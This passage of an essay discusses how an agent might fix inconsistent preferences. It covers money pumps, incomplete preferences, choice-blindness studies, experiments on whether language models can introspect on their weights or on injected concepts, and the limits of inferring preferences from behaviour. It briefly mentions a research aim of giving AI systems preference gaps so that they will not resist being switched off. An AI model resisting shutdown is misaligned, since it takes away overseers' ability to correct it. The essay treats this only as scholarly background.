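Restricting the quantity of goods involved isn't enough. Suppose the agent has two prices only for its first apple, and values all further apples at exactly $1. It can still sell its first apple for $2, buy an apple back for $1, and repeat this, because any apple it buys when it has none counts as its first.

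Restricting trade does limit the harm from inconsistent preferences. Many people refuse to exchange things they hold sacred for ordinary goods, or allow the exchange in only one direction. Someone might spend money on a child's safety but never accept money to reduce it. If her preferences about money are inconsistent, she can lose money through trades, but no series of trades can reduce the child's safety. The diner could limit her losses in a similar way by setting aside $10 a year to spend on changing her mind about pizza, though losing that money would still be bad by her other preferences.

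The same restriction gives her less reason to reform. If her losses can never exceed $10 a year, she might sensibly decide that keeping three tastes she enjoys is worth the money.

### Comparing now with three steps ago

Steve Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, gives a reply based on how people actually make comparisons. No one can hold a whole future in mind at once, so we attend to some features of each option and ignore others. He imagines that someone has won a prize and can choose from these:

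- A: five lovely plates
- B: five lovely plates and ten ugly ones
- C: five plates that are merely all right

She chooses B over A because B has more plates and she can always find a use for the spares. She chooses C over B because C has a higher average quality, and A over C for the same reason. These choices form a cycle because different pairs draw attention to different features.

The example is hypothetical, and one reader, Yaakov T, asked in *All of Yaakov T's Comments + Replies* whether someone who cares about average quality wouldn't also take A over B, which would remove the cycle. Byrnes answered that seeing the same five lovely plates in both sets may give her the idea of using only the good plates from the larger set and putting the rest aside. The idea is less likely to occur to her when she compares B with C, where no plates match. At least some people might therefore choose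 in a cycle.

Suppose a seller charges her 25 cents for each swap, from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. Byrnes expects her to catch on quickly, because she will also compare what she has now with what she had three swaps ago, which was the same plates and 75 cents more. Each swap had something for it and something against it, and her choice depended on which she noticed, but the three swaps together only lose her money.

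This answers the apple puzzle well for an agent who directly prefers having more money. She has a reason to trust the comparison across the whole sequence more than the separate swaps, because that comparison doesn't depend on what happens to catch her attention. An agent with no preferences beyond the two exchange rates for apples would see no loss, and the puzzle would still apply to her.

The reply also requires memory, which a language model would lack if it made each swap in a new conversation.

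Noticing the loss gives her a reason to stop trading, but not to change her preferences. She could refuse the last swap and still prefer B to A, C to B and A to C. Byrnes thinks people do become more consistent over time, because noticing and stopping a conflict between two preferences lets them satisfy both better. This rewards the habit of looking for such conflicts, so the habit grows stronger.

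### Selection from outside

Agents can also become more consistent without wanting to. *Agency and Coherence* describes an imagined population of simple things that copy themselves, each with random reflexes for turning one situation into another. Some turn A into B, B into C and C back into A, so they end up where they started. Others never undo their own work, so when their reflexes happen to lead to a situation that helps them reproduce, they get there more reliably and leave more copies. Once consistent agents are common, they can also exploit the inconsistent ones, which strengthens selection for consistency.

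Training can have this effect on a neural network. In a passage the essay quotes, Yudkowsky describes an agent that trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. Training that penalises the lost apple will adjust the agent until it stops making this series of trades. Neither the agent nor the training process has to read a preference off the weights. *Agency and Coherence* adds that the pressure to become consistent is weaker for a model that trains alone than for one among rivals looking for a weakness to exploit.

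An agent may also lose more than it gains by becoming consistent. A commenter on the essay compares two agents in a race. One never slips and takes 1 unit of time per step. The other takes 0.99 units but has a 1% chance of slipping at each step. If any slip loses the race, the faster agent wins only if it never slips. The chance of that is about 50.5% over 68 steps (0.99⁶⁸) and just under 50% over 69, so the less consistent agent is more likely to win any race of up to 68 steps. The commenter notes that the calculation no longer holds once the other agent can exploit the slips.

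Selection could explain why many agents are fairly consistent without solving the apple puzzle, but it does not give the diner a reason to change. It also removes only the conflicts that cause trouble in practice. If onion, pineapple and mushroom never appear on the same menu, selection will not remove her cycle.

### Gaps that may need no repair

Kay, who cannot rank a beach holiday against a painting course, has a better case than the diner for leaving her preferences alone. She could still lose a day at the beach by swapping seven days there for the course, then swapping the course for six days at the beach. In *there are no coherence theorems*, Thornley proposes a simple policy that prevents this, under which an agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. Kay would then refuse the six days because she had already given up seven.

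Thornley proves that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the policy did force Kay to act against a preference. It would have to forbid some option B, because she had earlier turned down a better option A, and leave her only with some option C that is worse than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Everything she could now get would be worse than A, so she would have foreseen this and kept A.

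The diner can't use the policy so easily. She has turned down mushroom in favour of pineapple, and the seller now offers her onion. She prefers mushroom to onion, so under the policy she should refuse. Refusing would keep her from trading in a full circle, but it would go against her preference for onion over pineapple. Foresight alone wouldn't protect her either, since a seller can pump her even after announcing every offer. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* presents a pump of this kind that assumes only that she stays rational, and believes she will, at the points she could reach by choosing rationally.

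Real agents rarely know all the trades in advance. Kay might turn down two good holidays and later find that only worse versions of both are left, so her policy forbids everything. Thornley answers that her ignorance would be to blame, not her preferences. This is partly right, since someone with complete preferences can also turn down a good option and regret it when circumstances change. But complete and transitive preferences have a practical advantage. An agent that has them, and only accepts trades it likes at least as much as what it holds, will never end up with something worse than it started with. It doesn't need to know what offers are coming and, unlike Kay, it doesn't need to remember what it has refused.

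Gustafsson uses money pumps that he considers compelling to argue that rationality requires agents to satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and Independence. Thornley asks instead whether advanced AI will in fact satisfy these axioms. If Thornley is right about gaps in preferences, Gustafsson's arguments for Transitivity and Independence are weakened too, because they assume that preferences are complete. Bales suspects that the argument for Completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model how an advanced AI will behave, but he does not defend this at length.

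Some of the dispute is about what "coherence theorem" means. A commenter on *there are no coherence theorems* objected that one could equally say there are no impossibility theorems about voting, since those also rest on assumptions someone might reject. Thornley replied that he was using other writers' definition, on which a coherence theorem must show that any agent without a utility function is liable to choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards.

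*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) extends the case for gaps in preferences. It considers agents whose preferences may have gaps but contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. At each choice, the agent lists the plans it now finds acceptable and removes any that was worse, at an earlier point, than another plan on the list. The rule only breaks ties between acceptable plans, so the agent never has to choose against its preferences. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule will neither accept a sure loss nor pass up a sure gain, and he extends the result to choices with uncertain outcomes.

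Such an agent may gradually come to behave as if it had no gaps. After Kay gives up the seven-day holiday for the course, she refuses the six-day holiday, just as she would if she preferred the course. After enough choices, every gap might close in this way. That would be a problem for Thornley, who hopes to use gaps to design AI systems that will not resist being switched off.

Petersen answers with a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off, we can predict where it will end up, but it has not acquired a preference, because it could have gone either way when it started. For agents that can come across options they had never considered, he proves that the gaps in their preferences don't close unless new options appear, and that the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far the gaps can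 close.

A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this moves the problem to the beginning, because if the agent settles on a complete plan at the first step, the gaps in its preferences immediately stop affecting its behaviour. Petersen's answer works if we care whether the agent was free to choose a different plan, but it is less reassuring if we care how the agent acts afterwards. It also leaves a problem for Kay if she has only behavioural access to her preferences, because her record would look the same whether she preferred the course or was following a rule. Some agents may have reason to fill their gaps deliberately, through a contract between the parts of themselves that disagree.

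### Values that depend on the situation

A more general objection is that a single fixed utility function is the wrong standard for minds like ours. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that people, animals and probably advanced AI systems do not have unchanging final goals, but learn values that influence their decisions only in some contexts. On this view, an agent that replaced its values with one function would be giving up the kind of values it had rather than repairing itself.

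An agent's values can vary with the situation without conflicting, but the agent can lose out when it trades between situations. Suppose a woman spends an hour driving across town to save $5 on groceries, then pays $40 for an hour of childcare to make up the time. She has sold an hour for $5 and bought one for $40, losing $35. She can avoid this loss by valuing her time consistently in those two decisions, without changing the rest of her values.

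This answer assumes that she can find the places where her situations meet, and there may be a great many. It also gives her no reason to reduce all her values to one function. Whether learning pushes minds in that direction anyway is an empirical question, and *Contra “Strong Coherence”* asks for demonstrations of systems that become more coherent as they train. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable language models give more coherent answers, but this is indirect evidence, because comparing different models does not show how any one of them changed during training.

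## Finding out what one prefers without reading one's own code

An agent that has decided to remove a conflict between its preferences needs to understand those preferences in some detail. Before the pizza diner breaks her cycle, she would like to know how strongly she prefers one topping to the other in each pair, what influences her choices, and whether one of her three choices is a mistake. She can ask herself or study her own choices as an outsider would.

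### Explaining choices one did not make

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of what produces their choices, and that when they explain a choice they mostly infer a plausible reason afterwards. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) note in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* that this idea encouraged policies that rearrange people's options instead of helping them choose better. If the idea is right, a diner who asks herself why she prefers onion on her pizza will come up with a general theory about pizza eaters, which an onlooker could also have supplied.

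Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues later found a way to catch people inventing reasons for their choices. In their first experiment, published in 2005, participants picked the more attractive face from each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it, but on three trials used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of the swaps when they happened, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment. Some people justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had, which cannot have been why they chose the other one.

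The effect, called choice blindness, extends beyond faces. *Magic on the Menu* describes a version in which supermarket customers tasted two jams or two teas, said which they preferred, and were then asked to taste it again and explain why. The jars had an opening at each end, and the experimenters had turned them over, so the customers tasted the one they had not chosen. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* lists similar findings for sounds, textures and smells, and for moral and political opinions.

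A person's explanation of a choice gives little sign of whether they made it up. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers compared the reasons people gave for their real choices with the reasons they gave when the choice had been swapped for an option they had not picked, and found no significant difference on measures such as certainty, detail and emotion. An agent therefore cannot trust its explanation of a preference just because the explanation is confident and specific, though the finding does not prove that people also invented the reasons for their real choices.

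It is less clear how much choice blindness shows about preferences. The experiments test whether people notice that an outcome is not the one they chose, and someone who barely preferred one face to the other has little reason to notice a swap. People may also register a swap without mentioning it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence for this, some of it from pupil size. Forgetting alone doesn't seem to explain the effect, since *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* finds that poor memory is not enough to produce it.

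A false record of a preference can also change the preference. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites experiments in which people who had accepted a swapped outcome later shifted their preferences. Genuine choices may also change preferences. Several studies suggest that after choosing, people like the chosen option more and the rejected one less, though *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* notes that others dispute this. If these findings hold, testing oneself by choosing between every pair of options may change some of one's preferences.

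### How well people know what they weigh

Morris and colleagues had each participant make 100 choices between two homes to rent. A table listed nine attributes of each home, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. Someone who gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, for instance, will often take a larger home with a worse kitchen. The researchers estimated the nine weights from the choices alone and compared them with the reported weights.

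The reports were much more accurate than Nisbett and Wilson's view would suggest. The correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another, where 1 is a perfect match. It averaged 0.57 in a study of real films, in which participants later had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to guess the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

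Part of this accuracy came from people with an easy task. About half the participants in the studies of homes used a single attribute, so they could score a perfect correlation by naming it. Without the people who used a single attribute, the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes, and 0.52 for films.

People could have reported their weights accurately without introspection, by watching themselves choose and inferring the weights. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to another person, who tried to infer the weights and earned a bonus for accuracy. These observers did fairly well with homes, where their correlations averaged about 0.63, but worse with films, at about 0.32. The people who had made the choices did better in both cases, even without a bonus. They knew something that an observer with the same record did not, which is what introspective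 access requires.

The choosers might have relied on memories of earlier choices, or on beliefs about their own tastes, instead of observing how they chose. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain all of their advantage over observers. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in traits such as age and background. The researchers accept that neither finding is conclusive.

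People were less good at reporting how they combined the attributes. Some added up all nine with different weights, while others used shortcuts, such as treating every attribute they cared about as equally important. Between 35% and 47% of participants identified their whole method correctly, compared with the roughly 17% that Morris and colleagues expected from guessing.

*Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of parents choosing schools, found weaker self-knowledge. It reports that 16% of the parents' choices would have been different if they had used the weights they said they used. For each of seven attributes, it also correlated the weight implied by parents' choices with the importance they said the attribute had, and these correlations averaged only 0.39.

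The 0.39 and the 0.80 measure different things. For each attribute, the study of parents tested whether those who said they cared more about it also gave it more weight. Morris and colleagues tested whether each person put the nine attributes in roughly the right proportions. If nearly everyone cares more about a home's size than its kitchen, a person can do well on the second measure by knowing what people generally care about, which is why the comparison with observers matters.

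Morris and colleagues' results are also compatible with the choice-blindness experiments. Their participants were told to attend to how they chose, and a table of nine attributes gave them names for what they were weighing, whereas someone comparing two faces has no such list. Pizza toppings are probably more like faces in this respect, so the diner may know which slice she prefers without knowing why.

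Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and Morris and colleagues could not find a trait that predicted it. People who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others, so the diner can't use how insightful she feels to judge how far to trust her introspection. She could test it by writing down which factors she thinks she weighs and using them to predict her next twenty choices, but then she would be watching her own behaviour again.

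### Language models that report preferences

Researchers can test a language model's self-knowledge more directly than a person's, because they can create the preference themselves and then ask about it.

An easier test is whether a model can predict what it will do. Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical scenarios. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports that they found a model predicted itself better than a second model with the same information about it could. Binder and colleagues acknowledged that the model might be running through the scenario internally and reporting the result. This would still count as introspective access, because the second model couldn't do it. But it gives the model one answer at a time. The diner would find the same cycle without ordering if she imagined each menu and noticed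 which slice she would take.

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) asked models for the weights behind their choices. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the test on Qwen3, a family of models with publicly available weights. They invented 100 characters, such as a Gregor Samsa who wants a washing machine, and gave each one random preferences over five attributes, such as noise and price. A character's utility for an option x is

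U(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ)/(maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where xᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest values it can take, and pᵢ is the character's weight for that attribute.

The researchers trained each model to choose whichever option had the higher utility for the character, without telling it the weights used to calculate that utility. In separate conversations, they asked it to make more choices and to state the weights. The weights were random, so a model could not have guessed them from common sense. It also could not have inferred them from its earlier answers, because it couldn't see those answers.

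Plunkett and colleagues had found that models reported such weights accurately. In the replication, the models learned to choose by the weights long before they learned to report them. Early in the training of the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, the weights implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the ones the researchers had set, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, the correlation for its choices had risen to 0.92 and the correlation for its reports to 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report. Smaller models chose about as well but did not learn to report accurately, and two of them tended to report the opposite of what their choices implied.

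Atkinson and colleagues suggest that whether a model can accurately report a preference depends on where training stores it. A network processes text in a sequence of layers, and a preference stored in a late layer may take effect too late for the model to put it into words. A 40-layer model could not report its preferences accurately when they trained all its layers, but its reports were markedly more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. They also measured which parts of the trained weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. These overlapped more in models that reported accurately, with an average similarity of 0.34 compared with 0.08 in the others. This suggests that the accurate reports came from the same stored preference as the choices.

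These results are the most relevant for a model trying to find out what it prefers, but they come from a favourable case, because the preferences belonged to fictional characters and each character's could be written as a single utility function. Atkinson and colleagues did not test whether a model with cyclic preferences could report the cycle. The early version of their largest model also shows how self-repair could go wrong. Its reports had little to do with its choices, so they would have been a poor guide to what to change.

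In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict their own behaviour without being trained to do so. Their benchmark has four tasks, such as predicting a particular word in one's own forthcoming answer. Overall, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), and Naphade and colleagues conclude that the models have privileged access to their own behaviour. Unlike Binder and colleagues, however, they did not first train the other models on the target's behaviour. The target might therefore have had an advantage only because it already responds that way, while the others had no chance to learn how it responds.

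The task closest to preferences uses ethical dilemmas with two possible actions. Naphade and colleagues had a model reason through each dilemma ten times and recorded how often it chose each action. They then asked it, without letting it reason in writing, to predict its decision. They also asked it to answer the dilemma immediately. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned decisions than its immediate answers were.

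The model may have managed this by thinking harder about the dilemma. Naphade and colleagues looked inside another model, Qwen3-32B, and found that asking for a prediction made it spread its attention more evenly over the text. They conjecture that this led to a broader and more careful analysis. If so, the model predicted its decision by partly working it out rather than looking up a moral preference it already had.

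### Language models that report other internal states

Some of the most widely discussed experiments on introspection in models don't involve preferences. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) planted concepts in versions of Anthropic's Claude and asked whether the models noticed. As a network processes text, each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. Lindsey asked a model to talk about a word, such as "dust", recorded its activations, and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference served as a pattern for that concept. To plant the concept, Lindsey added this pattern to the model's activations in a different conversation, after telling the model that researchers might inject a thought and asking whether it detected one.

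To succeed, the model had to say that it noticed something and then name the concept. If it named the concept first, it could have found out by reading its own answer. The two best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey chose the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, they never claimed to detect one. Adding the same patterns while the models answered unrelated yes-or-no questions did not make them say yes more often.

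In one failure, a model injected with the concept of the ocean denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections could make a model lose track of the question or produce garbled text. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. All the models in the study were older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 20% figure may not hold for newer ones.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. Lindsey edited Claude's answer to include an irrelevant word, "bread", and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident, but it was more likely to say the word was intended if Lindsey had also planted the concept of bread in its activations before the edited answer. Claude apparently compared the answer with its earlier activations, so changing those could mislead it. Many participants in Johansson and Hall's experiments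 failed to compare the face they were shown with the one they had chosen, although an out-of-place word is easier to spot than a swapped face.

Singh and colleagues doubt that results like these show introspection. They say an introspective report must depend on something that nobody could work out from the text the model received. It must also come from a representation of the model's own state, not just from the ordinary processing that produces any answer. For example, a model uses its activations to classify the mood of a film review, but nobody thinks it is introspecting when it does this.

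Singh and colleagues first examined two earlier studies that seemed to show models reading their own activations. In one, Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, gave the model examples from each group, and asked it to sort new ones. The sentences described good and bad behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could do as well as the model from the words alone, before the network had processed them. When they used an arbitrary grouping unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always giving the more common answer.

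In the other study, Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked models how strongly they held to a fact when the prompt contradicted it, for example by insisting that the capital of France is Rome. Gemma 3 27B chose the correct one of three groups for the strength of its own knowledge 48% of the time. A classifier given only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was correct 57% of the time. The model may have relied on something as simple as how common the names were.

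Singh and colleagues accept that nobody could detect an injection in Lindsey's test from the text alone, but suggest that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual. To check this, they added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had seemed to pass a version of Lindsey's test, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, they still could not reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

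This weakens the case that models detect injections as such, but it doesn't settle what Claude does, because Singh and colleagues had no access to the version Lindsey tested. Lindsey also required Claude to name the right concept, and noticing that something is unusual doesn't explain how it could do that. In another of Lindsey's experiments, models could copy out a sentence while separately reporting a concept injected over it, which suggests that they can sometimes distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues conclude only that these tests haven't shown introspection, not that models lack it. They did not examine Naphade and colleagues' benchmark or the experiments on reported weights.

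The second of Singh and colleagues' conditions may be stricter than self-repair requires. If a model can state its weights accurately when an outsider could not, it can use them, whether or not it represents its own state in their sense. The first condition matters more, because a report that anyone could work out from the text adds nothing to what the agent could learn by watching itself.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of such a report. A language model's temperature is a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Researchers had found that a model could sometimes tell its own temperature. Song and colleagues then asked a model to write either a crazy sentence or a factual one. Whatever the setting was, the model generally reported a high temperature after the crazy sentence and a low one after the factual sentence. It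 was judging its temperature by the sentence's style, which another model could do just as well.

Self-repair also requires an agent to change its internal states, and Aoki and colleagues tested whether models can do this. They had four models repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns and gave them a score after each turn. The score depended on the models' activations, for example on how positive the sentence seemed to them internally, but the models did not know that. If they could sense and adjust their activations, they could have worked out how to raise the score. They showed no reliable control, and the effects were small. Lindsey found that models could represent a word more strongly when he told them to think about it, but those models knew which word to think about. A model may be unable to change an internal state if it can't identify which one to change.

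### Three agents who make the same choices

If the diner gives up on introspection, she can still consult the record of her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no number of choices is enough on its own for her to work out what she wants and where she goes wrong.

They describe an agent in two parts. The reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation, and represents what the agent wants. The planner p turns those wants into behaviour, including any mistakes the agent tends to make. Together they produce a policy π, which is what the agent does in every situation:

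p(R) = π.

An observer sees only π and has to work backwards to p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann show that at least three very different pairs always fit. Applied to the diner, they look like this:

| Menu | She takes | Reward R | Reward −R | No preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onion or pineapple | Onion | Onion 1, pineapple 0 | Onion −1, pineapple 0 | Both 0 |
| Pineapple or mushroom | Pineapple | Pineapple 1, mushroom 0 | Pineapple −1, mushroom 0 | Both 0 |
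| Mushroom or onion | Mushroom | Mushroom 1, onion 0 | Mushroom −1, onion 0 | Both 0 |

In the first reading, she wants what R describes and competently takes the slice with the higher reward. In the second, she wants the opposite but chooses so badly that she always takes the slice she wants less. In the third, she doesn't care about pizza and follows a fixed rule for what to take from each menu. She always orders the same slices in all three readings.

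The first reading makes her look rational only because R gives onion a different reward on different menus. We could rule that reading out by requiring each topping to have the same reward on every menu. But this would leave the fixed rule, along with three more natural readings, all of which fit her choices equally well. In each of the three, she has a consistent ranking and one of her choices is a mistake. For example, she might like onion best and mushroom least, and choose mushroom over onion by mistake.

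Any reward function fits any policy if we assume a planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy anyway. For example, the diner's orders are compatible with a love of olives that she never acts on.

This matters only if she changes, since every reading predicts the same behaviour until then. Self-repair does change her, because it keeps the reward and replaces the planner. Suppose she decides that she wants −R and has been terrible at getting it. Once she becomes competent, she will refuse every slice she used to order. If she wanted R all along, she will have made things as bad as she can. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever an agent does, there is some reward function for which it falls short of the best it could have done by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Her past behaviour does not rule out any reward function,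 so she cannot rely on it to avoid this danger.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

A natural reply is that some of these readings are absurd. Scientists also have endless theories that fit their data, and they prefer the simplest. The simpler reading here seems to be that the diner likes pizza, rather than that she hates it and always fails to avoid it.

Armstrong and Mindermann test this using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how complicated something is by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Write K for this length. Any program that describes a fitting pair (p, R) can also produce the policy, with one short extra instruction to apply p to R. So

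K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant.

This holds for every pair that fits, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But all three readings in the table are easy to build from the policy. For the fixed rule, we use the policy as the planner and set every reward to zero. For the competent diner, we reward only what the policy does, as we could for the twitching creature, and have the planner take the highest reward. For her opposite, we change the sign of the rewards and have the planner take the lowest. Each reading adds only a few instructions to the policy, so all three are about as simple as any explanation can be.

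Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible reading from its reverse. For any planner p, we can define a planner −p that treats each reward as if it had the opposite sign, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

The reversed pair of preferences and decision rule fits the diner's choices whenever the original does, and describing it takes only one extra instruction, to change two signs. If she really likes onion best and makes one mistake, her choices fit equally well with an account in which she likes onion least, usually takes what she likes less, and makes one mistake in doing so.

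The last part of the argument is that sensible readings are more complicated than the three in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons for this but no proof. A sensible account has to say how large each of a person's biases is and when it operates. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people wanted would have to separate how much they valued the chocolate from how much the number changed what they would pay. A standard simplicity rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra binary digit needed to describe it. If the sensible account needs even 100 more digits than the absurd one, the rule makes it 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely.

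This part of the argument is less secure than the others. The complexity of a description depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true account of a person is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring the few operations they use to be short, which seems fair. But even if they are wrong about the complexity of sensible accounts, the diner still could not use simplicity to choose between a sensible account and its reverse.

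They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time makes little difference. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated would exclude the three readings in the table, but other absurd readings could take their place, such as one in which the agent follows a fixed rule on some menus and competently seeks rewards on the rest.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

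The theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so collecting more choices would not help. It describes agents that always do the same thing in the same situation, although Armstrong and Mindermann note this is mainly for convenience. The crucial assumption is that the planner could be anything. To get an answer, the diner has to rule out some planners, and she can't learn which ones from her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions that rule out planners normative, because they define what counts as choosing well or badly.

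The strongest assumption is that the agent makes no mistakes. The traveller's utilities depended on this assumption, but it fails for the diner, whose choices violate the axioms.

A weaker assumption, common in research on inferring preferences from behaviour, is that the agent makes random mistakes, and makes fewer of them when the options differ more in value. The probability of choosing i over j is then σ(uᵢ − uⱼ), the same function as in the model of several rankings. Each of the diner's toppings wins one pair and loses one, so the best-fitting utilities for all three are equal, and each choice has a probability of 1/2. If she faces the three pairs ten times and always makes the same choice from each, the probability of her record is 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion, and no other set of utilities makes it more likely. Random error therefore can't explain an agent that makes the same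 mistake every time.

An observer can also infer an agent's preferences by assuming it has a particular bias. No fixed daily discount explains why the agent planned on Monday to wait for 30 units of money but took 16 on Tuesday. If we assume it divides a reward's value by one plus the delay in days, both choices fit, and we can infer that it values money at face value. Owain Evans and colleagues have used this approach to estimate people's biases and preferences together.

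The choices still don't show whether the agent's impatience is an error in its planner or part of its reward. If we treat it as an error, the agent wants the 30 and should learn to wait, but if we treat it as part of the reward, the agent got what it wanted on Tuesday. The same ambiguity arises when people fail to save for retirement. An observer who assumes these people choose well will conclude that they don't much care about retirement, while one who believes they are weak-willed will take their plans more seriously than their spending.

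In practice, people often agree when they judge one another's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and hope researchers can identify a small set of them that would be enough to infer preferences from behaviour. The diner could apply such assumptions to herself, for example by trusting choices she made sober over choices she made drunk. But the two also point out that judgements of rationality differ between cultures, and that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

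The experiments on introspection also depend on such assumptions. Morris and colleagues could check people's reports only because they assumed that each participant combined the attributes in one of a few familiar ways and kept the same weights throughout. If a participant had chosen the homes she disliked, they would have inferred weights with the wrong signs. It is reasonable to ignore that possibility when people are choosing homes to rent, but it would be riskier to ignore it when studying an unfamiliar kind of mind.

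Introspection can sometimes reveal a preference that choices leave ambiguous. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only one unlikely holding could beat, but Bob has been betting as if he has it. She matches his bet. She may want to win money and expect to win because her cards make her the favourite. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he is betting so confidently. These two rewards are exact opposites, yet either could lead her to match the bet.

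Armstrong and Mindermann use the example to show that we could settle the matter if we could read Alice's algorithm and knew what its parts meant. But Alice may not need to read it, because she may remember whether she was thinking about her cards or about Bob's face. Morris and colleagues' results suggest that people can often report what they took into account. The diner might likewise recall that she chose mushroom over onion only because she was worried about her breath. That memory would give her information about the choice that her record of orders does not contain, though it would not prove that the choice was a mistake, since fresh breath may be one of the things she wants.

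## Choosing which preference to give up

Suppose the pizza diner has learned all she can about her tastes and still prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Reversing any one of these preferences would break the cycle and leave her with a ranking. She can't choose the repair with the highest expected utility, because she won't have a utility function until she has made the repair.

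She could instead try to choose the repair that would get her the slice she prefers when all three are on the menu. Reversing her preference for mushroom over onion puts onion at the top of her ranking, reversing onion over pineapple puts pineapple there, and reversing pineapple over mushroom puts mushroom there. But her preferences among those toppings form a cycle, so her preferences among the repairs do too.

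Her other preferences may determine which one to give up. If she is buying slices to resell, for example, she only has to look up their prices. When nothing else she wants favours one repair over another, she needs a different kind of rule.

### Reversing the weakest preferences

One rule is to reverse as little as possible. Suppose she prefers onion (A) to pineapple (B) by 3 cents, pineapple to mushroom (C) by 2, and mushroom to onion by 1, where each amount is the most she would pay for the swap. A seller could then take up to 6 cents from her each time she went round the cycle. The table shows what she would have to reverse to reach each possible ranking.

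| Ranking | Preferences reversed | Total strength reversed |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 1 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 2 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 3 |
| A, C, B | B over C, C over A | 3 |
| B, A, C | A over B, C over A | 4 |
| C, B, A | A over B, B over C | 5 |

The agent gives up the least preference strength by reversing its preference for C over A, which ranks the toppings A, B, C. Mathematicians draw each preference as an arrow and call a set of arrows that includes at least one from every cycle a feedback arc set. Under the rule, the agent finds the feedback arc set with the smallest total strength and reverses every preference in it.

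This is easy with three toppings, but ten options have more than 3.6 million rankings, and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A method that works through sets of options instead of whole rankings can handle twenty options, which form only about a million sets, but not a hundred. The problem is NP-hard, and every known method that always finds the smallest repair takes enormously more work as the list gets longer. An agent that has compared every pair can get as close to the smallest repair as it likes in a more manageable time. It can also ignore any preference that isn't part of a cycle.

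The rule makes good sense when cycles come from random slips. If the strength of each preference reflects how unlikely it is to be a slip, the smallest change gives the ranking that the agent most probably had all along. But the diner has already ruled out slips, so her only reason for reversing her weakest preference is that she would rather make a small change than a large one.

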